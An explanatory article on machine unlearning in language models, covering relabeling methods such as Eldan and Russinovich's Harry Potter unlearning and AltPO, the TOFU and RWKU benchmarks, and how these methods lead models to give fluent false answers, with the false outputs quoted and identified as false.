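# False replacement answers from language models unlearned on substitute targets

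## What does it mean to make a model forget by giving it other answers?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or facts. People ask for this when they object to what a model has learned from the web. For example, a rights holder may find that a model can recite a novel, or a private person may want a chatbot to stop answering questions about them. Retraining the model without the text would solve the problem but is enormously expensive, so researchers look for shortcuts. One is to train the existing model to give different answers about the subject. This partly works, but it tends to teach the model invented facts.

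The best-known case is a model that Microsoft researchers released in 2023. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes their attempt to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama2-7b, an openly available language model from Meta. The original model answered "Who is Harry Potter?" by identifying him as the main protagonist of J.K. Rowling's fantasy novels. After about one GPU-hour of further training, it answered that Harry Potter "is a British actor, writer, and director". It also gave his two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon" and placed Snape, a teacher in the books, in the 1990s television show *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*.

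These answers are grammatical, specific and false. Someone who had never heard of Harry Potter would presumably ask who that is, but the model supplied a nationality and three professions, with no sign that anything was missing. The same model's outputs are less strange when the prompt isn't a question of fact. It continued "Ron and Hermione went" with "to the park to play some basketball", which isn't false and is a reasonable continuation for a story about any two people with those names.

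### What the training changes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called the logit $z_i$, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the original Llama model gave "magic" a probability of 22%, "at" 17% and "the" 9%. After 120 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's training, the probability of "magic" was zero to four decimal places and that of "the" was 57%.

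Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of texts. Each position in a text has a target token $t$, and the loss there is the cross-entropy $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to $t$. Reducing the loss raises $p_t$ and lowers the combined probability of the other tokens, since all the probabilities sum to 1. In ordinary training the target is the next token of the text, so after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" it would be "Ron". Relabeling is unlearning that keeps the original prompt or text but replaces the true continuations with substitute targets. Eldan and Russinovich's substitutes were estimates of what a model unfamiliar with the Harry Potter books would write next.

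The forget set contains the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains those whose influence should stay. Unlearning is usually judged against a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Eldan and Russinovich, for example, start with a model trained on data $X$ that includes the books $Y$, and try to make it imitate a model trained only on $X \setminus Y$. Imitation is appealing because retraining takes so much compute. They report that pretraining Llama2-7b took more than 184,000 GPU-hours.

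### Nothing in particular, a refusal, or a substitute

Unlearning methods differ in what, if anything, they train the model to say about the forgotten subject. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three families.

Suppression methods lower the probability of a true passage $x$ by minimizing $\log p(x)$, without training the model on a replacement. The simplest is gradient ascent, which increases the loss on the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO, a related method that is more stable. Refusal training pairs each question $q$ with a response $r$ such as "I don't know" and minimizes $-\log p(r \mid q)$. Relabeling, which Ye and colleagues call counterfactual tuning, instead pairs $q$ with a false but plausible answer $\tilde a$ and minimizes $-\log p(\tilde a \mid q)$.

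Refusal training and relabeling therefore use the same training method. They differ in the content of the target, since a refusal, unlike a relabeled answer, makes no claim about the subject. Some methods train the model both away from the true answer and toward a substitute.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried all three families on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters in *RWKU* and printed some of the answers. The model had to forget Paris Hilton in the middle column of the table and Marlon Brando in the right-hand column.

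| Training | Who is the great-granddaughter of Conrad Hilton? | Which 1961 flop did Brando direct and star in? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Paris Hilton | *One-Eyed Jacks* |
| Suppression (gradient ascent) | Paris Hilton | "The Teaser" |
| Suppression (NPO) | "Paris Bennett, the American Idol contestant" | *The Appaloosa* |
| Refusal | "I don't have the answer to that question." | *One-Eyed Jacks* |
| Relabeling (toward fabricated descriptions) | "Barron Hilton Jr.'s daughter", several times over | *A Streetcar Named Desire* |

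The type of answer does not always match the family of method. NPO sets no replacement, yet it produced the most polished invention in the table, a different Paris with her own career. Refusal training produced a polite refusal in one case and the correct film in the other, where the prompt was a fill-in-the-blank sentence. These are a few selected examples. Jin and colleagues report that gradient ascent, NPO and relabeling generally tend to make the model give wrong answers, while refusal training usually leads to refusals. False answers, which relabeling trains the model to give, are therefore also a risk of suppression.

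### Confabulation and its neighbours

Here, a confabulation is a fluent, specific and false answer about the forgotten subject. Hallucination is a broader term for any false content that a model presents as fact, on any subject. An unlearned model can also produce gibberish, abstain (answer that it does not know or cannot say), or leak the truth.

*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) includes two outputs about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a made-up author whose father is a civil engineer and whose mother is unemployed, according to the training data. After NPO, the model answered a question about the father's profession with gibberish that begins "bHs she San's his el friend". After AltPO, the paper's own method of training on alternative answers, the model confabulated, saying that the father was "a well-known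 actor" and the mother "a dedicated military officer". The AltPO output is much more fluent, but a reader could believe it, while nobody would believe the gibberish.

Training a model to abstain does not guarantee that it will, either. In the same set of examples, a model trained to give "I don't know" answers responded to a question about another author's father with "hh alloof. hopefully."

The Harry Potter model leaked when it completed a prompt about the wizarding insult for people of non-magical parentage with "Mudblood", as the original model had. Asked for famous fictional schools, it gave "Hogwarts School for Magic", which it attributed to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. Eldan and Russinovich count this as a leak because the school's name survived. Pinborough is a real novelist, but the "Harry Hex" series is made up, so one answer can be both a leak and a confabulation.

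### TOFU: authors who never existed

It is hard to judge whether a model has forgotten something without knowing how it would behave if it had never learned it. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) got around this by inventing the knowledge. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, each as 20 question-and-answer pairs, for 4,000 pairs in all. An early version was suspiciously uniform, with most authors born between 1970 and 1980 and book titles full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". So for the final version they set attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

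Fine-tuning then teaches a model about these authors. For Llama-2-7B, this raised the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. The unlearning task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The retrained model takes little compute to produce, because it is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. The removed authors appear in no other data, so the retrained model has not been trained on them. This convenience largely explains TOFU's popularity. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses it.

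Two numbers summarize a TOFU result. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one on questions about the forgotten authors. It starts from a quantity that Maini and colleagues call the truth ratio. One of their questions asks in which genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes. The correct answer is historical fiction; a wrong answer in the same wording says romance. For each question $q$, the truth ratio divides the average probability of five such wrong answers $\hat a$ by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer $\tilde a$:

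$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents correct for answer length, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A ratio well below one means that the model still assigns a higher length-corrected probability to the true answer. The ratios for all the forget-set questions form one distribution for the unlearned model and another for the retrained model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves and converts it into a p-value, called the forget quality. This is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *Negative Preference Optimization* counts a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Llama-2-7B scores around $10^{-19}$ before unlearning when there are 20 authors to forget.

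A high value means that the test found no difference between the models, which is weaker than showing that they are alike. The smallest task also gives the test less data. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 40 forget-set questions at the 1% level and 400 at the 10% level. A model can also score low without ever having learned the material. Maini and colleagues ran the test on the plain pretrained Llama, which had never seen any of the invented authors, and it scored 0.003 at the 10% level. Forget quality therefore measures how closely a model resembles one particular reference model, including whatever that reference model learned about answering questions on invented authors in general.

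Model utility, the second number, measures what the model can still do elsewhere. It covers questions about the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. On each set, Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and a version of the truth ratio that rises when the model favours the truth. They combine the nine results in a harmonic mean, so a very low value for any one of them greatly lowers the total. *TULIP* (2026) instead uses "model utility" for the average word overlap alone, so its values are not comparable with the original ones.

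Neither forget quality nor model utility measures what the model writes about the forgotten authors. Forget quality is calculated from the probabilities of sentences prepared in advance, and model utility excludes the forget set. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish can achieve strong forget quality, because it may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Mekala and colleagues found that such models do not always have low model utility, as Maini and colleagues had expected them to. With 20 authors to forget, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.68 and a model utility of 0.64, slightly above the 0.62 of the model before unlearning. But GPT-4o mini, which Mekala and colleagues used as a judge, rated only about 20% of NPO's answers about the forgotten authors as coherent and consistent with the question, compared with 86% for AltPO. The judge accepts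 any plausible answer, true or not, so this measure detects gibberish but not confabulation.

### RWKU: people the model already knows

RWKU, the benchmark behind the Hilton and Brando answers, tests whether a model has forgotten what it learned in pretraining about 200 real public figures. Jin and colleagues chose the figures by the popularity of their Wikipedia pages and kept only questions that Llama 3 could already answer. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models (2026)* therefore applies RWKU to models as released, without first training them on the facts.

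The benchmark provides the target's name and the original model, but no forget set or retain set to train on, so Jin and colleagues had the model write descriptions of the person and used those as the forget set. The evaluation has 13,131 probes about the targets, including fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, which use role play, hints or another language to elicit the answer. Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring knowledge. For example, after unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

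RWKU is closer than TOFU to the requests a developer might face, but it has no retrained model for comparison, because nobody is going to pretrain Llama 3 again without the data about Stephen King. The main score on the forget probes is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the right order, and lower is better. Mekala and colleagues object that no one knows how low it should go, because even an ideal retrained model would give plausible text considerable probability.

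Word overlap also does not reliably distinguish a false answer from a true one. NPO's sentence about Paris Bennett also repeats the question's reference to Conrad Hilton, so it contains "Paris" and "Hilton" in the right order. Under this rule, it would get a full score, as if the model had remembered Paris Hilton.

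## How did the Harry Potter method choose its substitute words?

Eldan and Russinovich published their method in October 2023, before TOFU or RWKU existed, so they also had to devise their own test of forgetting. Llama2-7b had learned the books very well. In the Microsoft post announcing the work, they say that even a prompt as bland as "When Harry went back to school that fall" led the model to write a detailed story set in Rowling's world. They also mention reports that the model's training data included books3, a collection that contains the series and many other copyrighted works, including novels by one of the two researchers.

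### Why they rejected a negated loss

Eldan and Russinovich write that the obvious method, gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the loss, did not look promising for the books. They explain why with two example sentences.

Suppose the book continues "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is'" with the word "Harry". A reversed loss would make "Harry" less probable there. But the name is at the start of the sentence, so a reader could predict it without knowing the novels. The model would be unlearning what "my name is" means. General knowledge of English is enough to predict most words in a novel, so penalizing those predictions damages the model's English.

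Completing "Harry Potter's two best friends are" does require knowledge of the books, but a reversed loss works badly there too. The original model gives almost all of the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". The derivative of the cross-entropy $-\log p_t$ with respect to the target's logit $z_t$ is $p_t - 1$, which is only $-0.01$ when $p_t$ is 0.99. The reversed loss therefore has the weakest effect where the model is most certain, and it would take a very large number of steps before "Ron" was no longer the most likely token. "Hermione" would then take its place.

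Eldan and Russinovich wanted to give the model a plausible alternative for every token in the text. For this they used the generic prediction, their term for what a model with no training on the Harry Potter books would have predicted next at each position. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the results.

### A model with extra training on the books

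Training a model further on a text is easy, while training it to forget the text is hard. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama2-7b for three passes over the Harry Potter material and called the result the reinforced model. This model tends to bring up Harry Potter even when the prompt doesn't mention him. It continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, and "The scar on his" with "forehead".

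The reinforced model is useful for comparison. If extra training on the books raises a token's logit, the token probably has something to do with the books. If the logit stays put, the token is probably just ordinary English. Eldan and Russinovich therefore take the original model's logits and move them in the opposite direction from the reinforcement:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

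Each $v$ is a model's full list of logits. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the penalty applies only to tokens whose logits rose. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and Eldan and Russinovich used $\alpha = 5$. The token with the highest resulting value becomes the generic prediction. After training on these predictions, the model was much less likely to complete "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was" with "Harry Potter".

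Eldan and Russinovich point out two weaknesses in the formula. Suppose a passage has Harry leave Dumbledore's office to find a friend. The original model ranks "Ron" first and "Hermione" second, while the reinforced model, which predicts the plot more accurately, reverses the order. If only the logit for "Hermione" has risen, the formula lowers only that logit, and the probability of "Ron" goes up.

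The other weakness looks more serious. When a prompt contains a major character's name, the original model already gives the continuation a probability near 1, so extra training barely changes the prediction and the formula has almost nothing to subtract. People checking whether the model had forgotten Harry Potter would try these prompts first.

### A dictionary of generic names

The second source of labels deals with such prompts by changing the names. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the text and asked it to list the names and expressions peculiar to the books, with a generic alternative for each that would still fit the passage. Together the answers made a dictionary of about 1,500 anchor terms. Some of its entries are:

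| Anchor term | Generic version |
|---|---|
| Harry | Jon |
| Ron | Tom |
| Hogwarts | Mystic Academy |
| Quidditch | Skyball |
| Slytherin | Serpent House |
| Felix Felicis | Fortune Elixir |
| Apparition | Teleportation |

Eldan and Russinovich then replaced the anchor terms in the text, ran the original Llama model on this translated version, and recorded its predictions. If an unknown person's name replaced "Harry Potter" in "Harry Potter studies", they would expect the model to continue with something like "art", "the sciences" or "at the local elementary school" rather than "magic".

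Eldan and Russinovich decided against simply giving the word "Harry" the same internal representation as "Jon" everywhere in the model, because a user could get around this by switching the names in the prompt and translating the output back. They wanted to remove the link between Harry Potter and magic, so in training the prompt keeps the original names and only the target comes from the translated text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later gave this name change a causal interpretation in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*.

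Most of the substitutes in the table are still fantasy terms. Hogwarts becomes Mystic Academy, and Quidditch becomes Skyball. The original Llama therefore makes its predictions from a text that is still a story about magic, but with unfamiliar names.

### Combining the two

The full procedure cuts the text into blocks of 512 tokens. For each block, the original model processes the translated text and the reinforced model processes the untranslated text. The labels then come from

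$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}\right)$$

where $v_{\text{translated}}$ holds the original model's logits on the translated block. Eldan and Russinovich refer to the earlier formula when they describe this step in words, but their pseudocode, Algorithm 1, applies the offset to the predictions on the translated text.

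This matters for a prompt like "Harry Potter's two best friends are". On the untranslated text, both models assign almost all the probability for the next word to "Ron" or "Hermione", so the earlier formula gives hardly any rise. On the translated text, the original model assigns "Ron" a much lower probability, so the gap between the two models is large, which makes the penalty large too.

This example uses three tokens and invented logits. The prompt is "Harry Potter studies", and the translated version replaces Harry Potter with a generic name. Suppose "magic" still ranks first after the translation, perhaps because earlier sentences in the block mention spells.

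| Token | Original model, generic name | Reinforced model, "Harry Potter" | Rise after ReLU | Generic value with $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 − 15.0 = −12.0 |
| the | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 |
| law | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |

The label is "the", which has the highest value. Without the ReLU, the label would be "law", because its logit happens to be 0.8 lower in the reinforced model and the formula would turn that drop into a bonus of 4.0. This would raise its value to 5.0, although the original model gave it the lowest probability of the three. Eldan and Russinovich say only that the version with the ReLU seemed to give better results.

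In the final stage, the original model trains on the untranslated text with these labels as targets. In the invented example, the loss after "Harry Potter studies" is $-\log p_{\text{the}}$. Each label is a single token, so the training data don't record how far it outscored the alternatives.

Eldan and Russinovich print a passage with its labels. After "clutching at", the label is "her", where the book has "Ron". "Jack" replaces "Harry", and "the" replaces the first piece of "Ravenclaw", the name of a school house. When the characters direct their wands into every nook and cranny, "gaze" replaces "wands". These are all reasonable English continuations. The model learns to produce them after a prompt full of Harry Potter names, which would otherwise have led it toward more Harry Potter text.

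The procedure also has to record which position in the translated text corresponds to which position in the original, because "Hogwarts" and "Mystic Academy" can have different numbers of tokens. Llama's tokenizer also splits "Harry" differently depending on whether a space precedes it. Eldan and Russinovich leave these details to their code repository, but Liu and colleagues wrote the following year that the code was not available, and they re-implemented the method from their understanding of the paper. Their results for the method may therefore differ from what the original code would have given.

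### "Hi, my name is Jon"

The dictionary can produce training targets that are inconsistent with their prompts. For example, the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" is translated by replacing "Harry" with "Jon", so the original model correctly predicts "Jon" at the end. But the training prompt still begins with "Harry", so the model would learn that Harry introduces himself as Jon.

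Eldan and Russinovich found that this did cause inconsistent completions, and they made two changes. They leave an anchor term's later appearances in a block out of the loss, so the model isn't trained on the second "Harry" in the example. They also lower the logits of the generic versions of anchor terms that have already appeared. If "Harry" occurred earlier in the block, "Jon" is less likely to become a later label. Liu and colleagues still count name inconsistency among the method's known problems, and their own version changes the generic name back to the original in the predictions.

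Both of these fixes concern names. Nothing similar keeps the invented facts consistent, and the sample outputs suggest that they conflict. Harry's best friends are a talking cat and a dragon in one completion and two classmates called Sarah and Emily in another.

### What the training changed

The text to be forgotten was the books (2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries about them. The final stage made two passes over this text with the new labels and took about half an hour on four A100 GPUs. That is about two GPU-hours, while the paper's abstract gives one.

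Eldan and Russinovich tracked the model over 120 training steps. The familiarity score in the table measures how much the model's completions reveal about the books, and lower is better. The other three columns give next-token probabilities, two for the prompt "Harry Potter studies" and one for a prompt in which the hero feels the scar on his forehead during a class.

| Steps | Familiarity score | "magic" | "the" | "forehead" (first piece) |
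|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 80 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 120 | 0.007 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Most of the fall in the familiarity score came in the first 20 steps, while the probability of "magic" hardly changed. Some associations faded much faster than others. In a prompt about the headmaster's tower, the probability of the first token of "Dumbledore" dropped from 72% to 13% within 20 steps, and to zero within 40. In a prompt about the scar, "forehead" still had a probability of 19% after 120 steps, compared with 62% for "hand".

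Some of the substitutes that rose in probability are close to the dictionary's wording. Given a prompt about the imposing building in Diagon Alley run by goblins, the original model answers Gringotts, the wizards' bank. The unlearned model answers "the Academy of Magic", and the probability of "Academy" rose from zero to 25% over the 120 steps. The word may come from the training labels, since the dictionary's name for Hogwarts is "Mystic Academy", although Eldan and Russinovich don't say so. Other substitutes also fit the fantasy genre. The Knight Bus, which picks up stranded wizards, becomes the "Magic Express", and a magic mirror that should show Harry his parents shows him his "own soul".

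The model's general ability fell slightly. Eldan and Russinovich ran seven standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of school science and common sense, and all seven scores were lower after 120 steps than before. The largest drop was on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, from 0.440 to 0.414. HellaSwag, in which the model chooses a sensible continuation of a situation, fell from 0.577 to 0.557, and WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, fell from 0.663 to 0.657. None of the benchmarks covers subjects close to Harry Potter, and Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that the model may also forget material such as the Wikipedia article about the books. They assume that further training on the material that should be kept would easily repair this, but they report no test of it.

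They also ran an ablation study, testing each source of labels without the other. With the reinforced model alone, whatever settings they chose, the familiarity score "never dropped by more than a factor of 0.3", presumably meaning 30%. This version failed completely on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends, as one would expect if the original model is already certain of the answer.

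The dictionary alone, with $\alpha$ set to zero, did much better. Eldan and Russinovich could match the combined method's familiarity score this way, but benchmark scores fell further, to 0.54 on HellaSwag, 0.70 on ARC-Easy and 0.61 on WinoGrande. So the dictionary seems to account for most of the answer replacement, and adding the reinforced model lets the method reach the same familiarity score with less damage to benchmark performance.

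### How they scored forgetting

Eldan and Russinovich based the familiarity score on 300 prompts, each written by GPT-4 from a random 300-word chunk of the books. GPT-4 then graded the completions. A completion with a name or detail unique to Harry Potter got the top grade. One that was only typical of the books, such as one that mentioned wizards when the prompt hadn't hinted at them, got the second-highest grade. Lucky guesses and completions that showed no familiarity added nothing to the score.

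In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain how the score is calculated. Each completion earns one point for the top grade or 0.2 for the second, and the total is divided by the number of completions. On that scale, 0.290 is 87 points out of a possible 300, and 0.007 is about two points. Those two points could come from two completions that clearly refer to the books, or from ten that contain something vaguely similar.

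The evaluation scored completions by how much they revealed about the books, regardless of whether they were true. The answer that Harry Potter is a British actor reveals nothing about the books, so it scores zero, the best possible result. "I don't know who that is" would also score zero. The evaluation therefore gave Eldan and Russinovich no reason to prefer settings that led to an honest answer over settings that led to an invented one.

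The test prompts also made false answers harder to notice. GPT-4 was instructed to write statements or fragments that could come from the books, and to avoid explicit questions. A model that continues a story fragment with Sarah and Emily instead of Ron and Hermione has written a different story, but if it gives a wrong name in answer to a direct question, it has misinformed someone. A test made mainly of fragments will contain more of these alternative stories than a chatbot's users would see.

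A second familiarity score uses probabilities instead of completions. For 30 prompts, Eldan and Russinovich sorted the likely next tokens by hand into those peculiar to the books and generic ones, then averaged the total probability of the book-specific tokens. This average fell from 0.244 to 0.006 after unlearning. The result agrees with the first score, but like that score, it doesn't detect false statements, since a generic token can begin a false statement as easily as a true one.

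The size of the drop is also in some doubt. Lynch and colleagues ran the completion test on the released model and got about 0.09, more than ten times the published figure. This was a drop of 77% from their score for the original Llama, whereas the published scores imply a drop of 98%. Grading may account for some of the gap. Eldan and Russinovich found GPT-4 inaccurate at this task and checked their final model's completions by hand, while Lynch and colleagues relied on GPT-4. Lynch and colleagues also argue that the measure favours this method in particular, because a high score requires terms specific to Harry Potter, which the training is designed to avoid.

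Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves and released the model so that others could look for more. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) soon reported Harry Potter questions that the model still answered correctly. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) applied Eldan and Russinovich's method to other models. Given ordinary prompts, Llama-2-7B then produced no Harry Potter references, but Llama-3.1-8B produced them 22.7% of the time.

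### Microsoft's explanation for the inventions

In the Microsoft post, Eldan and Russinovich write that without knowledge of the books "the model resorts to hallucination". They describe this as an inherent trait of Llama2-7b rather than a byproduct of unlearning, and say that the model often invents an answer about a generic or fictional entity instead of answering that it lacks the information. They considered the problem worth future work but outside the scope of their project.

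They give no figures for how often the original Llama does this, but the explanation fits how the labels are made. The labels start from Llama's own predictions about people and places with unfamiliar names, so if Llama tends to make up a profession for a stranger, the labels will contain made-up professions. The inventions still depend on the unlearning, because the original model answered "Who is Harry Potter?" correctly. The training taught it to treat Harry Potter as a stranger, and nothing in the procedure steers the labels toward an admission of ignorance.

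People who tried the released model got similar results on basic facts about the series. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) lists an answer describing *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* as "a mystery novel written by Chris Moriarty". When asked about Rowling, the model denied that she had written the series. When asked who did, it replied that no book series called "Harry Potter" exists. All three answers are false, and the last two are hard to reconcile with the first.

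Asking a model for honesty doesn't necessarily prevent false answers. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, a user asks the model whether it knows what a muggle is and tells it not to make anything up. The model correctly says that a muggle is a person without magical abilities, but then attributes the Harry Potter books to Terry Pratchett, another British fantasy writer. A reader who recognized the definition as correct might well trust the attribution too.

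### Would it work on non-fiction?

Eldan and Russinovich doubt that their results would carry over to every kind of text. They suspect that the many invented words and distinctive names in the Harry Potter books helped. "Quidditch", for example, is easy to find and replace. A textbook has fewer such terms, and many of its ideas don't depend on any particular word. If someone tried to make a model forget an economic theory by replacing the economist's name, the model might still be able to explain the theory. Eldan and Russinovich are uncertain how far the technique can remove such abstract content, and say it would need adapting.

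Eldan and Russinovich were unsure how much their method depended on GPT-4's existing knowledge of the books when it compiled the dictionary. Their preliminary experiments suggested that a model can still pick out the relevant names in a text it doesn't know. For unusual expressions, they proposed counting short word sequences to find the ones typical of the text, but left a proper study of this for later.

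## How do methods train a model on whole alternative answers?

Eldan and Russinovich chose their substitutes one token at a time, so they never decided what the finished model should say about Harry Potter. Many later methods start from a list of questions and true answers. The researchers get a complete false answer to each question, usually with the help of a language model, and train on it. They don't need a dictionary of names, because a language model can change a profession or a date as easily as a name. They can also read the false answers before training on them.

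One such method is AltPO, which Mekala and colleagues developed on TOFU's fictitious authors. They think NPO leads models to write gibberish because it provides no replacement answer. "I don't know" is a replacement, but it is the same for every question and looks nothing like the model's usual answers. They argue that learning it takes larger changes to the weights, which can damage the model's writing. A false answer in the style of the true one should be easier to learn.

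### Where AltPO gets its false answers

The model writes the alternative answers itself, before any unlearning. Mekala and colleagues show it a question with the true answer and ask for another version of the answer with "some alternate plausible facts that change answer details". They leave worked examples out of the prompt because these biased the results. The model writes five alternatives per question, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the answers differ. Mekala and colleagues use several to keep the model from becoming certain of a single false answer.

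This is what the model wrote when the question was about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents:

| Answer | Father | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| True | civil engineer | unemployed |
| Alternative 1 | florist | renowned chef |
| Alternative 2 | renowned chef | leading scientist |
| Alternative 3 | renowned chef | leading scientist |
| Alternative 4 | dentist | well-respected financial advisor |
| Alternative 5 | renowned audiologist | veterinarian |

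All five are false and would sound reasonable to someone who had never heard of her. The second and third are the same sentence, so the five samples gave only four different answers.

Vaguer questions seem to work less well. One question was how the professions of Rajeev Majumdar's parents influenced his work. Two of the model's alternatives describe his father as a painter and his mother as an author. A third seems to swap their professions, and a fourth mentions a painter and an author without specifying which parent is which. Mekala and colleagues don't print the true answer, but this much agreement suggests that the model was partly repeating what it had learned about Majumdar.

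The AltPO paper acknowledges that a model that follows instructions poorly may reveal the original facts in the alternative answers it writes. A developer could have another model write them instead. When the plain Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on TOFU, wrote the alternatives, AltPO reached a forget quality of 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the usual version.

### How the loss works

AltPO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers normally use to make a chatbot prefer good answers to bad ones. Each training example contains a preferred answer and a rejected one. In AltPO the false answer is preferred and the true one is rejected:

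$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a\mid x)}{\pi(y_a\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x)}{\pi(y_f\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a question about a forgotten author, $y_f$ is the true answer and $y_a$ is one of the alternatives. $\pi$ is the probability under the original model, which stays fixed, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training. Each fraction is an answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start, so its logarithm is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if less likely.

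The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ converts the difference between the two logarithms into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when this number is close to 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the loss levels off. Mekala and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1.

Suppose the question is the one about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, and the alternative answer is the florist and the chef. The log-probabilities below are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

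| Answer | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineer, unemployed (true) | −2 | −40 | −38 |
| Florist, chef (false) | −30 | −20 | +10 |

Before training, neither answer has changed, so the expression in brackets is zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is $20 \times \log 2 \approx 13.86$. The loss starts at this value for every question, however well the model can answer it. After training, the difference between the two changes is $10 - (-38) = 48$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 4.8, $\sigma(4.8)$ is about 0.992, and the loss falls to about 0.16.

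The loss also flattens. If $m$ is the difference between the two changes, the slope is $-2\sigma(-\beta m)$, which goes from −1 at the start to about −0.016 when $m$ is 48. Training then pushes the two answers apart about one-sixtieth as strongly as it did at first. With a simpler loss, such as $-\log \pi_\theta(y_a \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)$, the slope stays at −1, so training keeps lowering the true answer's probability without limit.

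The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the true answer's log-probability fell by 48 and the alternative's didn't change, the loss would also be 0.16. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will say "florist". For example, AltPO's sample answer about these parents mentions an actor and a military officer, and neither appears in the five alternatives above. If that run used those alternatives, the model had learned to invent answers of this kind rather than just repeat its training targets.

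The full AltPO loss averages this expression over the alternatives and adds a term for facts that should stay:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AltPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y_a}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\right] - w_r \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_r)$$

The pair $(x_r, y_r)$ is a question about a retained author and its true answer, and the weight $w_r$ is 1, 2 or 5. This term trains the model to keep answering such questions correctly. Five alternatives per question make the forget set five times as large, so Mekala and colleagues go through it twice, which takes about as much computation as the ten passes they use for the other methods.

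### Two scores for the answers about forgotten authors

TOFU's scores don't measure what the model writes about the forgotten authors, so Mekala and colleagues added two that do. For one of them, forget utility, GPT-4o mini marks each answer 1 if it is coherent and consistent with the question and 0 otherwise, without being given the true answer. Forget utility is the average of these marks.

In the judge's instructions, one example answer to the question of what Raj Chen identifies as gives her gender as female, adds a date and place of birth, and scores 1. "I don't know about that" also scores 1 as a reply to a question about another author's childhood. But an answer that changes the surname Khasran to "Khasranav" scores 0. A model can therefore lose a point for misspelling an author's name, but not for making up her parents' careers. Mekala and colleagues say that slight changes to names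 keep AltPO below a perfect score.

The other score, cleanness indistinguishability, is meant to detect a privacy problem. If a model writes gibberish about one person and normal sentences about everyone else, an outsider can guess that the model was made to unlearn that person. A small classifier estimates the probability that each answer is not gibberish. As in forget quality, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the estimates for the unlearned model's answers with those for the retrained model's, and a high p-value is better. Like forget utility, this score doesn't measure whether the answers are true.

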